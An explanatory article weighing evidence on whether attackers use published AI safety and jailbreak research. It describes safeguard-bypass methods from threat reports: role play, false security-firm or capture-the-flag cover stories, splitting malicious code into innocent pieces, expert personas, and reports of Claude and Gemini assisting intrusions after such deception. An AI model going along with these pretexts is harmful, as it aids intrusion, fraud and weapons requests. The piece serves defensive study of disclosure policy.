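# Do Malicious Actors Use Published AI Safety and Evaluation Research?

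## The roadmap concern and what would count as evidence for it

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their AI models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, such as building a weapon or writing malicious software. Researchers inside and outside these companies test how well the refusals hold, look for ways around them, and measure what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. Much of this work is published as papers, code, data and the safety documents that accompany new models. The roadmap concern is that criminals, terrorists or hostile states learn how to misuse AI from published research meant to prevent misuse.

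The concern already affects what researchers publish. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured how well eight AI systems withstand known attacks but withheld the attack prompts, templates and code. They treated every decision to publish as irreversible because nobody can recall a published result. Under the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of large AI developers, the public gets the high-level findings of biology tests and trusted experts get the detailed threat models. Specific weaknesses stay private until the developer fixes them or a set period passes, for example twelve months.

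Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) warn in *Blueprints of Trust* that too much disclosure may give attackers "a roadmap to exploit vulnerabilities or bypass safeguards". They recommend publishing a system's design and how its makers tested it, but sharing exact instructions for defeating it only within trusted channels.

Outsiders cannot check a result if the details behind it are withheld. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) accepts that many details should stay confidential and proposes that independent auditors inspect them instead. Maple and colleagues also had a reason other than security for keeping their prompts private, which was to prevent developers from training models to pass that one test. In all these documents, the case for withholding is based on what an attacker could do with the material. Whether attackers actually do it is a separate empirical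 question.

### Jailbreaks, evaluation write-ups, system cards and open-weight models

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. In role play, a simple example, the user asks the chatbot to play a character who ignores the rules, and the chatbot answers in character. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) names a famous version, "Do Anything Now", in *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025). Developers have since programmed their systems to stop it, but GAO reports that role play can still succeed, particularly when combined with other techniques.

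An evaluation write-up is a report of tests of what harmful things a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold. Maple and colleagues wrote one about safeguards. They started from 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven categories of harm, and put them to the eight systems in plain form. Then they rewrote the requests with known jailbreak techniques and tried again. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. Maple and colleagues call the difference the resilience gap:

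resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

Here the difference is 88.92% − 81.35%, or 7.57 percentage points. A malicious reader of the write-up would learn that role play was among the most effective categories of attack, but not which prompts worked or which system failed on which subject.

Other write-ups cover tests of dangerous capabilities, which examine what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS. One common design is the uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model.

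A system card, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, OpenAI's cards cover a model's abilities and limits, the company's safety tests, and evaluations by outside organisations. Google calls similar documents model cards, and Microsoft calls them transparency notes. They can include results on alarming subjects. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compares the chemical and biological tests that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported for three of their leading models.

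A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and alter its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. OpenAI released the parameters of its text generator GPT-2 in stages. In February 2019 it withheld those of the larger versions, fearing mass-produced fake news and reviews, and it released them later. A developer cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a published attack on an open-weight model may keep working indefinitely. Some people also make versions that no longer refuse harmful requests, known as uncensored models.

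### Which publication, and which reader

"Published research" covers material of very different use to an attacker.

| Publication | What it could give a malicious reader |
|---|---|
| Attack paper | A method for getting past safeguards, often with examples |
| Evaluation write-up | Which models are weak, on which subjects, and how weak |
| System card | The developer's own account of a model's dangerous abilities and of the safeguards around them |
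| Interpretability finding | Knowledge of which internal part of a model produces a behaviour such as refusal |
| Released code or data | Tools and prompts that work without much understanding |

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that a publication helps attackers most when they can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it alone. They call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone, and it depends on the kind of material published. A deep scientific insight helps skilled people who fell just short of finding it. Code is more useful to people with less skill, because experts could rebuild it from the paper. Model weights are most useful to people who cannot afford to train a model.

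Researchers often release their code. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks and found that 27 came with source code or prompts. Those 27 were more likely than the rest to acknowledge that the work could help attackers (70% against 44%), so awareness of the roadmap concern evidently does not always stop researchers from releasing such material.

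The readers also differ. A hobbyist breaks safeguards for amusement, or to get content that the model refuses to write. A forum criminal uses underground forums, online boards where people discuss, trade and sell the means of cybercrime. Most cybercrime relies on ready-made scripts, templates and services, according to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), so such a person would probably be more interested in released code than in a paper's argument. An organised group can afford to hire someone to turn a paper into a tool.

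A state service may employ researchers who would reach the same result on their own, in which case publication helps it little. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against generalising from that case, since many other attackers have far less talent and computing power.

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that developers, in their model reports, and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. For a lone terrorist, much of the risk from publication depends on whether the person lacks knowledge or materials, which Maple and colleagues considered for each category of harm before they published. Even a write-up that describes no technique could add to the risk by suggesting that AI is worth trying, which the Frontier Model Forum calls an attention hazard.

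Five kinds of publication and five kinds of reader make 25 pairings, and the answer for one may not apply to another. For example, evidence that criminals on forums ignore system cards would not settle whether state intelligence services study them.

### Four grades of evidence

People who argue about the roadmap concern often cite very different things as proof. It helps to sort them into four grades.

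- Exposure is evidence that an actor has read, linked to or mentioned a publication.
- Match is evidence that an actor used a method that had also been published, whatever its source.
- Traceable use is evidence that an actor used code, data, prompts or weights that derive from a publication.
- Difference made is evidence that the actor would have done less harm, or done it later, without the publication.

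The grades measure different things, and an actor need not pass through them in order. Someone can read a paper and do nothing with it, or use a published method without having heard of the paper. The exposure grade corresponds roughly to Shevlane and Dafoe's question of whether potential attackers will read and understand the research. The difference-made grade corresponds to what they call counterfactual possession, the chance that the attacker would have got the knowledge anyway.

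Difference made is the grade that matters most when deciding whether to publish, and it is the hardest to reach. It is also ambiguous, because the answer depends on which publications we imagine removing. If fifty papers describe role play, removing any one of them changes nothing, but removing all fifty might. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the argument, sometimes used to defend a risky paper, that another group would soon publish the same thing. They propose that researchers ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" On that view, the relevant comparison is with a world in which nobody published the method. Anyone who claims that a paper made no difference should therefore say what they are comparing it with.

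None of the four grades counts what defenders gain from the same publication, which is a large part of the case for openness.

### One invented case

Suppose a fraudster wants a chatbot to write emails that impersonate a bank. The chatbot refuses, but complies when he tries again with a role-play prompt. The company that runs the chatbot later finds the conversation, and one of its analysts recognises the technique from a paper published four months earlier.

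The analyst has a match. But the fraudster could have come by the prompt in several ways:

- He read the paper.
- He copied the prompt from an underground forum, where somebody had posted it after reading the paper.
- He copied it from a forum where it had circulated for a year, and the researchers had found it there too. Maple and colleagues, for example, invented none of their attacks. They collected them from academic papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions.
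- He thought of it himself, since asking a chatbot to pretend is not an obscure idea.

All four histories would leave the same conversation in the company's logs. The match adds little evidence, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose that, before seeing the prompt, the analyst gives a 5% chance that the fraudster's method came from the paper, directly or at second hand. Suppose also that 40% of people who jailbreak chatbots without the paper's help use role play, while everyone who takes the method from the paper does. The match then multiplies the odds of 5 to 95 by 1/0.4, or 2.5, which raises the probability from 5% to about 12%.

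For a technique that only 1% of jailbreakers would otherwise use, the same calculation gives about 84%. So a match with a rare method can be strong evidence, while a match with a common one such as role play is weak. But the calculation requires the share of attackers who would have used the method anyway, which an analyst will rarely know.

Showing exposure would take further evidence, such as a link to the paper in the fraudster's forum posts or a passage from it that he pasted into the chatbot. The dates also matter, because if he first opened the paper a week after sending the emails, he had read it but did not need it to send them.

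If the researchers gave their fictional character an unusual name and misspelled a word, and the fraudster's prompt contains both, his use of the research is traceable, even if he copied the prompt thirdhand and has never heard of the paper. The analyst still has to check which way the copying went, because researchers who collect prompts from forums can reproduce a forum user's misspellings.

Even then, it would be unclear whether the paper made a difference. Without it, the fraudster might have steered the chatbot toward the emails in small, innocent-looking steps, another technique that GAO describes. He might have downloaded an uncensored model or written the emails himself. To show that the paper mattered, the analyst would want something like a log of three weeks of failed attempts by other methods, then success on the day the fraudster copied the prompt. Even that log would be better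 evidence that the fraud would have happened later without the paper than that it would never have happened.

### Where the evidence comes from

Five sources supply most of the material for such judgements.

- Threat-intelligence reports are accounts by AI companies and security firms of malicious activity they have detected, though Hughes and colleagues note that the underlying data generally stay private.
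- Forum data are posts that researchers gather from underground forums and chat channels; CrimeBB, the collection that Hughes and colleagues used, holds more than 100 million of them from over fifteen years.
- Conversation datasets are collections of real exchanges between people and chatbots, in which researchers can look for jailbreaks and date them, but rarely learn who typed them.
- Model repositories are sites such as Hugging Face, where people upload open-weight models and altered copies of them, sometimes with a note of the code or paper they started from.
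- Court records can include a defendant's searches, downloads and messages, which makes them a promising place to look for exposure, though only among people whom the police have caught.

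## Three views on whether attackers use published research

Researchers and security analysts disagree about whether attackers use published AI safety and evaluation research as a roadmap. Some think the research helps attackers, some think attackers manage without it, and others think there is too little evidence to support either claim. Many writers combine parts of these views.

### Published research equips attackers

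According to Hughes and colleagues, new classes of software flaw and new high-end attack techniques rarely if ever emerge from the cybercrime underground, which lacks research funding, skills and equipment. These come from academics, private security companies and government security services. Criminals are good at adapting what others have invented and at building businesses around it. If AI follows the same pattern, the methods criminals use to bypass a model's safeguards probably originated elsewhere, and published safety research is an obvious possible source.

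Most criminals would never read a research paper, but they may still benefit from one. Since the 2000s, sellers of criminal tools have increasingly sold services instead, so a customer pays for an attack or for access to a hacked computer and never handles the software. One seller who reads a paper could therefore use it to supply many customers.

A second premise is that ordinary users' jailbreaks are simple. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) found that jailbreaks in a collection of over two million real conversations were no more complex than ordinary chat. They infer that everyday users' jailbreaks stay at a level of complexity that AI companies can learn to defend against, and they call this "a fragile equilibrium". Researchers could upset it by developing stronger jailbreaks that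 laypeople then copy. Copying a jailbreak takes much less skill than inventing one, so attackers would not need to understand the research. This is still a prediction. Researchers had already published the elaborate automated attacks that Creo and colleagues cite, and these had not visibly raised the complexity of what ordinary users tried.

The third premise is that some mistakes are permanent, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, points out in the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) that copies without safeguards circulate on the same public repositories as the originals.

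Some researchers withhold material for these reasons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that posting a powerful jailbreak openly is unsafe, because bad actors could use it to extract dangerous information before the developer responds. Rich Barton-Cooper had faced a decision about publishing in 2025, when he was working on ways to detect AI agents that secretly work against their users at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He planned to release his code, which included a prompt he had written for the research, but then asked himself whether a bad actor could repurpose it.

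He took two to three hours to turn the prompt into a jailbreak that worked reliably on one model. After about three days, he had confirmed that it worked on three of the four leading models he tried, without tuning it for each one. The jailbreak was also universal, meaning that it worked for many kinds of harmful request. Barton-Cooper later tested it on 23 models from seven companies, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. The nine most vulnerable models fully answered between 84% and 100% of the requests, while several newer models refused every one.

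Barton-Cooper published the results but not the prompt, which he shared with the affected companies he could reach. Some of them fixed the weakness. When he reported it to the company now called SpaceXAI, he received only an automated reply.

The case shows that a tool written for safety research can be adapted for misuse in a few hours, and that its author may not notice this at first. But every technique in the prompt was already public, and another jailbreaker independently arrived at a similar method. FAR.AI, the safety organisation Adam Gleave leads, also found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. A determined attacker might therefore have developed a similar attack without Barton-Cooper's code. The case involves no real attacker, so it is evidence of what a release could have enabled, but not of what criminals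 do.

Other researchers publish their findings but withhold the material behind them. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, a 2026 evaluation of how well AI writes attack code, released anonymised results but not the private targets, the attack instructions or the raw records of the models' work. Secrecy also slows defenders. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) found that 36% of a sample of peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology were in effect closed-source. It treats this as a failing, because defenders must rebuild an attack before they can test against it, and malicious actors may benefit from the delay.

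### The analogy with software security

Software security researchers have argued about the same question for decades, and they have far better data. Someone who finds a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker misuse a program, can tell the maker privately or tell everyone. They can also publish exploit code, a working program that takes advantage of the flaw. The maker then issues a patch, which users have to install. Most public flaws have a standard identifier, so researchers can compare the dates of publication and the first known attack.

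The strongest numbers supporting the concern that published research gives attackers a roadmap come from *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a 2021 study by the Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security. It used records from nearly 500 organisations and covered flaws published from 2017 to 2020. When someone released exploit code before the patch, attacks began on average 98 days earlier. Among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity, across six times as many organisations.

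The study's figures also show how strongly public code and attacks go together. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers used 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. So:

share attacked, with public code = 1.3 / 6.5 = 20%

share attacked, without public code = (3.7 − 1.3) / (100 − 6.5) ≈ 2.6%

A flaw with public exploit code was nearly eight times as likely to have a known attack. Publication may not have caused all of that difference, because attackers and people who write exploit code are often interested in the same flaws, and some of the code may have appeared after the attacks began. The same figures also partly support the other side. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*, a news report on the study, notes that about two-thirds of the observed exploitations had no known published code, though many kinds of attack don't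 need it.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms to compare security flaws that finders announced to everyone (full disclosure) with flaws they first reported through limited channels. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread to more of the firms, and the effect was larger in periods when many flaws became public at once. But the total number of attacks was about the same, because they also ended sooner. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Mitra and Ransbotham attribute the earlier end to faster countermeasures.

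Mitra and Ransbotham's result conflicts with Cyentia's, in which organisations took longer to fix flaws whose exploit code came out early (63 days on average against 53). But Mitra and Ransbotham studied the announcement of a flaw, while Cyentia studied the release of code that exploits it. An announcement may help both attackers and defenders, while working code may mostly help attackers.

An older study suggests that disclosing a flaw helps attackers who had not already found it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) recounts how Bilge and Dumitraş found 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

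More recent evidence is less favourable to the roadmap concern. According to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, Google's security firm Mandiant analysed 138 flaws that became public in 2023 and were used by attackers, and 97 of them had been exploited before a patch existed. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied a group of large US firms to which Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws. Those firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to Chinese firms without access. If publishing a flaw reliably brought attacks, the number of exploited flaws should also have risen, but it did not change relative to other large firms outside China. The sample includes only thirteen firms with access, and those firms kept fixing reported flaws as quickly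 as before. The result therefore suggests that publication is fairly safe when defenders find and fix the flaw before attackers use it, but it doesn't show what happens when a researcher publishes an attack on someone else's unfixed system.

The analogy with AI breaks down in several places:

- An exploit gets the attacker into a computer, which is often the crime itself. A jailbreak produces text or code that the attacker might get in other ways, such as from a different model.
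- Many organisations are slow to install patches. In the Cyentia data, they took about 22 days to fix half of their Google and Microsoft flaws and about 900 days for Linux and SAP. A company that runs a chatbot can change it for all users at once, so the dangerous period could be much shorter.
- A patch closes one flaw, whereas a jailbreak technique can work in many variations and on many companies' models. Google says that fixing such problems takes long-term work across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this and say that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. For open-weight models that people have already downloaded, there is no patch at all.
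- Jailbreaks have no public register with standard identifiers and dates on the scale of the software one, so nobody can simply repeat the Cyentia study for them.

The software figures also concern flaws and working code, and a system card that reports how often a model refuses dangerous requests contains neither. The analogy therefore supports worries about released attack code much more than worries about evaluation write-ups.

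### Attackers do without it

People who doubt that published research gives attackers a roadmap usually start by arguing that an attacker has no reason to use a sophisticated method when a crude one works.

Apruzzese and co-authors made this argument in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). Much research at the time concerned attacks on machine-learning systems such as spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers. Someone who has a model's parameters can calculate its gradient, which measures how each small change to an input would alter the output, and use it to quickly find an input that the model misjudges. Researchers published many such attacks. But Apruzzese and co-authors, who came from industry and universities, looked for a real attacker who worked this way and could not identify one, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based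 Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

Part of the explanation is that an outsider does not have the parameters of the system that guards a company's network, and often cannot query it either. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still relies on this point and adds that the practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model.

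Other work raised doubts about supposed real-world attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed such cases, mostly from a public list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. In some, academics had carried out the attack without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

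This history is a useful warning against treating a laboratory success as a threat, but it is less clear how far it applies to chatbots. Jailbreaks are often plain text that anybody can paste. Lack of access to model parameters once explained the absence of gradient attacks, but open-weight models come with their parameters. An attacker could also use most of a published method without its hardest part. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who follows much the same procedure as a gradient attack but picks changes at random and keeps whichever works best.

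The best evidence that simple methods are enough against today's chatbots comes from Hadley's organisation, which graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests related to terrorism. The models complied 17% of the time when the requests stated a harmful purpose, and 42% of the time when requests with the same technical content claimed to be for research. Inventing a research purpose takes no knowledge of the literature, so a person who can get what he wants that way has little reason to look for a paper.

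But simple methods may stop working as developers strengthen their models' safeguards. An attacker who fails with a simple lie could then turn to published research or switch to a model with weaker safeguards. The doubters expect attackers to switch models, and they are probably right about most attackers while such models remain easy to find.

The second premise is that criminals learn from one another. Hughes and colleagues think that commentators overstate the role of jailbroken models as hacking instructors, because newcomers value the company and identity that a criminal community offers as much as the knowledge. People with little skill also got less from AI coding tools than from scripts that others had already written. This premise is in tension with the same researchers' claim that the underground gets its new techniques from outside, but both can be true if a few skilled people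 bring in a method and everyone else learns it from them. In that case, a forum user's ignorance of the literature would be weak evidence that the literature didn't matter.

A third premise is that laboratory attacks rarely fit a criminal business. Hughes and colleagues identify dull work (administration, dealing with customers, and turning stolen assets into money) as a main obstacle to growth. A better jailbreak does not help with most of this work.

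Laboratory tests may also exaggerate how useful a jailbreak is to an attacker. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured jailbreak success separately from what models know and found that the two did not match. Researchers often use a second model to judge whether a response is harmful, and these judges tended to react to toxic-sounding language. A model can therefore count as jailbroken when its response sounds harmful but is wrong.

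This objection weakens as models improve and as graders become more careful. Hadley's organisation compared responses with what a competent person could find by searching the web, and checked the accuracy of answers on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. Fifteen of the 27 models went beyond public information in at least one answer about such weapons or explosives. An expert biologist reviewed a subset of the answers obtained with Barton-Cooper's jailbreak and found some of the instructions incomplete or scientifically flawed, but still judged that the models had provided extensive, actionable detail.

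Finally, some know-how is already for sale. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studied how people manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite. The researchers published their measurements partly because companies already sell this kind of manipulation, so they expected the results to help defenders more than manipulators. Even though manipulators had other sources, the researchers withheld their content templates and other tools because these would directly make misuse easier.

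### The record is too thin to say

The third view starts from Hadley's complaint that writers on terrorist misuse cover at length what the technology could do but have little on what terrorists will probably adopt. Tests can show that a model gives dangerous answers without showing that anyone has asked for them. Adoption depends on habits, organisation and psychology. It is slow even in ordinary businesses, and Hadley sees no obvious reason to think that terrorist groups are more agile.

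Hadley also disputes an argument from the doubters. Some scholars expect AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming terrorism, because terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, simple and easy to adapt. He agrees with nearly all of this but observes that an open-weight model without refusals meets all of those criteria. It also has no provider who could log its use or withdraw access. The same preference can therefore support opposite predictions, depending on whether the cheap and simple tool available at the time is a product of research. Only observations of what terrorists do could show which prediction is right.

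Such observations are scarce and arrive late. Arrests and prosecutions concern conduct from months or years earlier, and they cover only the cases that reach a charge. Tech Against Terrorism's tracker lists more than 30 cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in a real plot or attack, with links to more than 70 deaths. This is good evidence that violent people use AI, but it does not show whether they needed a jailbreak or, if they did, where they learned it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking, but the trainers could have learned from papers, from social media or by experimenting.

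AI companies could supply some of the missing evidence, but they keep much of what they know private. Anthropic and OpenAI pay outside researchers to find jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction, under agreements that bar the researchers from discussing their findings without permission. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. An outsider who sees a criminal use a technique therefore cannot check whether a researcher had reported it earlier. Anthropic has since opened a separate programme for cyberattack jailbreaks that has no such agreement and lets researchers publish after coordinating the timing.

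Even a large public record can give the wrong date for when attacks began. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected 3,758 software flaws with evidence of attacks and tried to establish when the attacks had started. For 2,401 of them, the date they had was the day a catalogue listed the flaw. For 1,041, the date fell on a day when a catalogue had added or imported a large batch, so the attack had begun earlier, often by years. They also found that one data collector had been recording the publication of exploit code as an attack, which accounted for 40% of the attack dates in their first measurement.

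A mistake of that kind matters because it makes attacks appear to begin at publication, the pattern we would expect if the roadmap concern were right. If this can happen in software security, which has identifiers and long-running catalogues, a timeline of jailbreaks assembled from screenshots and forum posts calls for even more caution.

Uncertainty about whether attackers use published research does not settle what to publish. Those who stress that publication is irreversible see the limited evidence as a reason to wait, while the search-manipulation researchers worried that withholding their measurements would leave defenders unable to judge how severe the problem is. Even one confirmed case of traceable use would show that publication sometimes equips attackers, though not how often.

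### Four questions that divide the views

The claim that attackers get their techniques from researchers is based on software attacks, which can take years of skill and special equipment to invent. Jailbreaks may be an exception, because anyone can experiment with a chatbot. If a technique appears on forums or in user communities before it appears in a paper, the researchers probably copied it. If it appears there only afterwards, the paper is a plausible source, though attackers and researchers could both have taken it from somewhere else.

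If attackers mainly use finished tools, researchers can remove most of the danger by publishing their findings but withholding code and prompts. That protects little if attackers can work from a written description. It is hard to tell from software data which is true, because exploit code usually appears soon after a flaw is announced, if it appears at all. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* reports that only about 4% of recorded flaws have public exploit code within a year, but when code does appear, the median delay is two days. AI coding assistants could also make written descriptions more useful to attackers by turning them into working programs, although Hughes and colleagues found that the assistants mostly helped people who already had skills.

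It is also unclear whether attackers use evaluation write-ups and system cards at all. Barton-Cooper worried that naming the most vulnerable models would point attackers towards them. A doubter would reply that someone can put the same request to five chatbots in a few minutes and learn more than they would from a table of averages. Signs of use would include misuse shifting towards a model soon after a report named it as weak, or attackers citing or sharing such reports among themselves.

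Much of the disagreement depends on what share of cases people assume analysts detect. Someone who reads a paper and applies the idea leaves almost no trace, whereas copied code can carry recognisable names and errors. Known cases will therefore tend to involve code, whatever the true mix of borrowed ideas and copied code. Attackers who run open-weight models on private computers are even harder to observe. Ten known cases would imply about twenty in total if analysts detect half of them, but about a thousand if they detect one in a hundred.

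## How attackers get past safeguards, according to AI companies' threat reports

AI companies can read what their users type, so their threat-intelligence reports come closer than any other source to showing how attackers try to get past a model's safeguards. Investigators link accounts to a hacking group, fraud ring or propaganda office, read the conversations, ban the accounts and publish some of the cases. The published cases usually describe who the attackers were and what they asked for, and sometimes what they did after a refusal, but hardly ever where they learned their methods.

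Before AI companies published threat reports regularly, the best overview came from news coverage. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Marchal, Xu and colleagues at Google DeepMind, collected about 200 incidents reported in the media between January 2023 and March 2024. In the great majority, people misused features available to any user, for example to impersonate a real person. Few incidents involved an attack on a model itself, and most of those were researchers demonstrating a weakness. But journalists rarely hear about failed jailbreaks, so news coverage is a poor guide to how often criminals attempt them.

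### Copied jailbreak prompts

The clearest case of copying is from January 2025, when Google (2025) described in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* how government-backed groups used its chatbot Gemini. According to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, groups from more than 20 countries had misused it, without finding any new techniques. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Nation State Backed Groups Using AI for Malicious Purposes* (2025) reports that groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea tried jailbreaking, writing code and researching targets.

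A few of these actors pasted in jailbreak prompts that were already public and added their own requests at the end, for example, for malicious software. These attempts failed. One group used this method to request a program that floods a website with traffic, then abandoned the session when the model refused.

This is stronger evidence than a match, because the actors copied published text. But Google did not identify the prompts, and hobbyists rather than researchers wrote many of the best-known public jailbreaks, including "Do Anything Now", so it is unclear whether the copied prompts came from research.

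Developers read the same public sources as attackers and can train a model to resist a prompt once it circulates, so copied prompts tend to stop working on chatbots that developers keep updating. These failures support doubts that publication helps attackers much. But Google could recognise the failed prompts as copies only because it already knew them. A copied prompt that Google had never seen would have been more likely to work, and its investigators would have been less likely to notice the copying.

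### Cover stories

Later cases involve little copying of this kind. The actors more often gave the model an innocent reason for the request.

In August 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In his standing instructions to the agent, he presented the break-ins as authorised security testing. In November Anthropic described a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators aimed Claude at about thirty organisations, told it that it worked for a legitimate security firm, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Security firms do break into their clients' computers with permission, so a hacker could easily think of posing as one without reading a paper.

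Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) describes another case, in which a hacker linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system he had already broken into. Gemini answered that a detailed response would not be safe. He asked again, this time claiming to be a contestant in a capture-the-flag exercise, a competition in which people practise hacking on systems built for the purpose, and Gemini helped. He then made the same claim in many later requests, including some about phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware). Google thinks he learned to do this from the first exchange.

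If the attacker already had a method from published research, he would probably have tried it first. He might still have started with the direct question because it was easier, so the log doesn't rule out that he had one. But he got past the safeguards by changing his story once after a refusal, which is what people who doubt that attackers use published research would expect.

Published research could still have suggested the idea. AI developers test their models on capture-the-flag problems and publish the scores in system cards, so a reader could infer that models will attempt them. But hackers have held such contests since the 1990s, and anyone who has entered one knows that the questions look much like a real attacker's. Google similarly notes that the same prompts would be harmless if they came from a real contestant. The trick also depends on the model being unable to check who is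 asking, which is obvious to anyone who has used a chatbot.

Members of an Iranian state group known as TEMP.Zagros or Muddy Water falsely claimed to be students finishing a university project, or to be writing a paper or an article on cybersecurity, when Gemini's safeguards interrupted their work on custom malware. Tech Against Terrorism did not publish its tests of such claims until 2026, so the group cannot have learned the technique from them, although earlier papers had described similar pretexts. The group carelessly gave Gemini a script that contained the address of its own control server and the encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

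### Small requests and ordinary ones

Some attackers got help from AI models without a cover story. In October, OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) described ChatGPT accounts that the company linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. The users wanted programs that steal passwords, a tool for controlling other people's computers, and ways to evade detection. IT Brew (2025) reports that the models refused clearly malicious requests with no legitimate use. The users then asked for individual pieces of code that had legitimate uses, and probably put the pieces together themselves.

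This matches the small, innocent-looking steps that GAO describes, but the match is weak, since programmers routinely divide a job into pieces.

OpenAI's full report for that month, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), found no evidence of new tactics. OpenAI also said that its models consistently refused "outright malicious requests" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2025). That claim does not cover the individual pieces of code, which were not outright malicious. A company can therefore truthfully report that its models refuse outright malicious requests while attackers still get a good deal of help.

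Much of the misuse that OpenAI finds involves nothing that a model would be likely to refuse:

- People applying for remote jobs under invented identities used ChatGPT to complete the application tasks, according to the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*.
- Accounts that overlapped with known China-linked hacking groups used it to support phishing and to write scripts, as OpenAI (2025) describes. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry.
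- Scammers had it write messages that were more engaging and less obviously the work of a non-native speaker, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).
- Propaganda accounts linked to China asked it for code to automate logins on social media sites, and had it polish their internal work reports, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026).

None of these people had any use for a jailbreak, so jailbreak papers could not have helped them. Published attacks could therefore explain, at most, the remaining misuse of chatbots, which may include the most serious cases.

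### Expert personas

In 2026 Google began to describe a more structured kind of prompt, in which the attacker tells the model to act as a security expert. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), the Chinese group APT31 used this kind of prompt with Gemini in the last quarter of 2025, together with an invented scenario. In one case the group claimed to be testing Hexstrike, a publicly available tool that connects AI models to hacking software, and had Gemini analyse possible attacks on particular targets in the United States.

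Google's next report, the May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, describes a group it calls UNC2814 that gave Gemini a similar role and a false story to get help finding flaws in routers and other small devices. The report also covers PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a fixed prompt containing a harmless persona so that the model will help operate the victim's phone.

Google calls this persona-driven jailbreaking and considers it a simple technique. It resembles role play, which researchers have described many times, so it counts as a match with published research. But AI companies' guides advise ordinary users to give a model a role because it tends to improve the answers, so an attacker who does this may only want better answers. The invented scenarios are clearer evidence that the attacker expected a refusal.

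The May report also shows how easily an analyst can match an attacker's technique to published work. Google lists expert personas under "LLM Jailbreak" in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that MITRE maintains. Because the catalogue is public, any technique that analysts can classify with it is already published. Classifying cases this way helps defenders compare them, but it does not show whether an attacker has seen the catalogue or the papers behind it.

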